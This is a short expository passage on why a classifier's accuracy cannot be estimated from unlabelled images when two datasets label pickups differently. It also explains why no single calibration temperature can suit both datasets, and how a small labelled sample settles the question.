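Suppose the two datasets from the earlier example contain the same images, and a tenth of them are pickups, which the first dataset labels "truck" and the second labels "automobile". A classifier that calls every pickup a truck is ten percentage points more accurate on the first dataset. A rule that estimates accuracy from only the classifier and the images gives the same estimate for both datasets, so it must be wrong by at least five points on one of them.

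The same problem can arise when both datasets use the same definitions. If the source dataset contains no pickups, its labels don't show which class pickups belong to. Either class is consistent with all the data available to the classifier and the rule. More unlabelled photographs of pickups, or more classifiers trained on the same source, would not show which is correct.

No single temperature can suit both datasets either. If the classifier is right on 90% of the other images, its overall accuracy is 91% on the first dataset and 81% on the second, so an average confidence that matches its accuracy on one is ten points off on the other. Any method without new labels has to assume something about the shift, such as that the labelling rules stay the same or that confidence falls along with accuracy. The unlabelled images alone cannot show whether that assumption is true, but the labels on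 a random sample of 100 pickups would show which dataset they came from.
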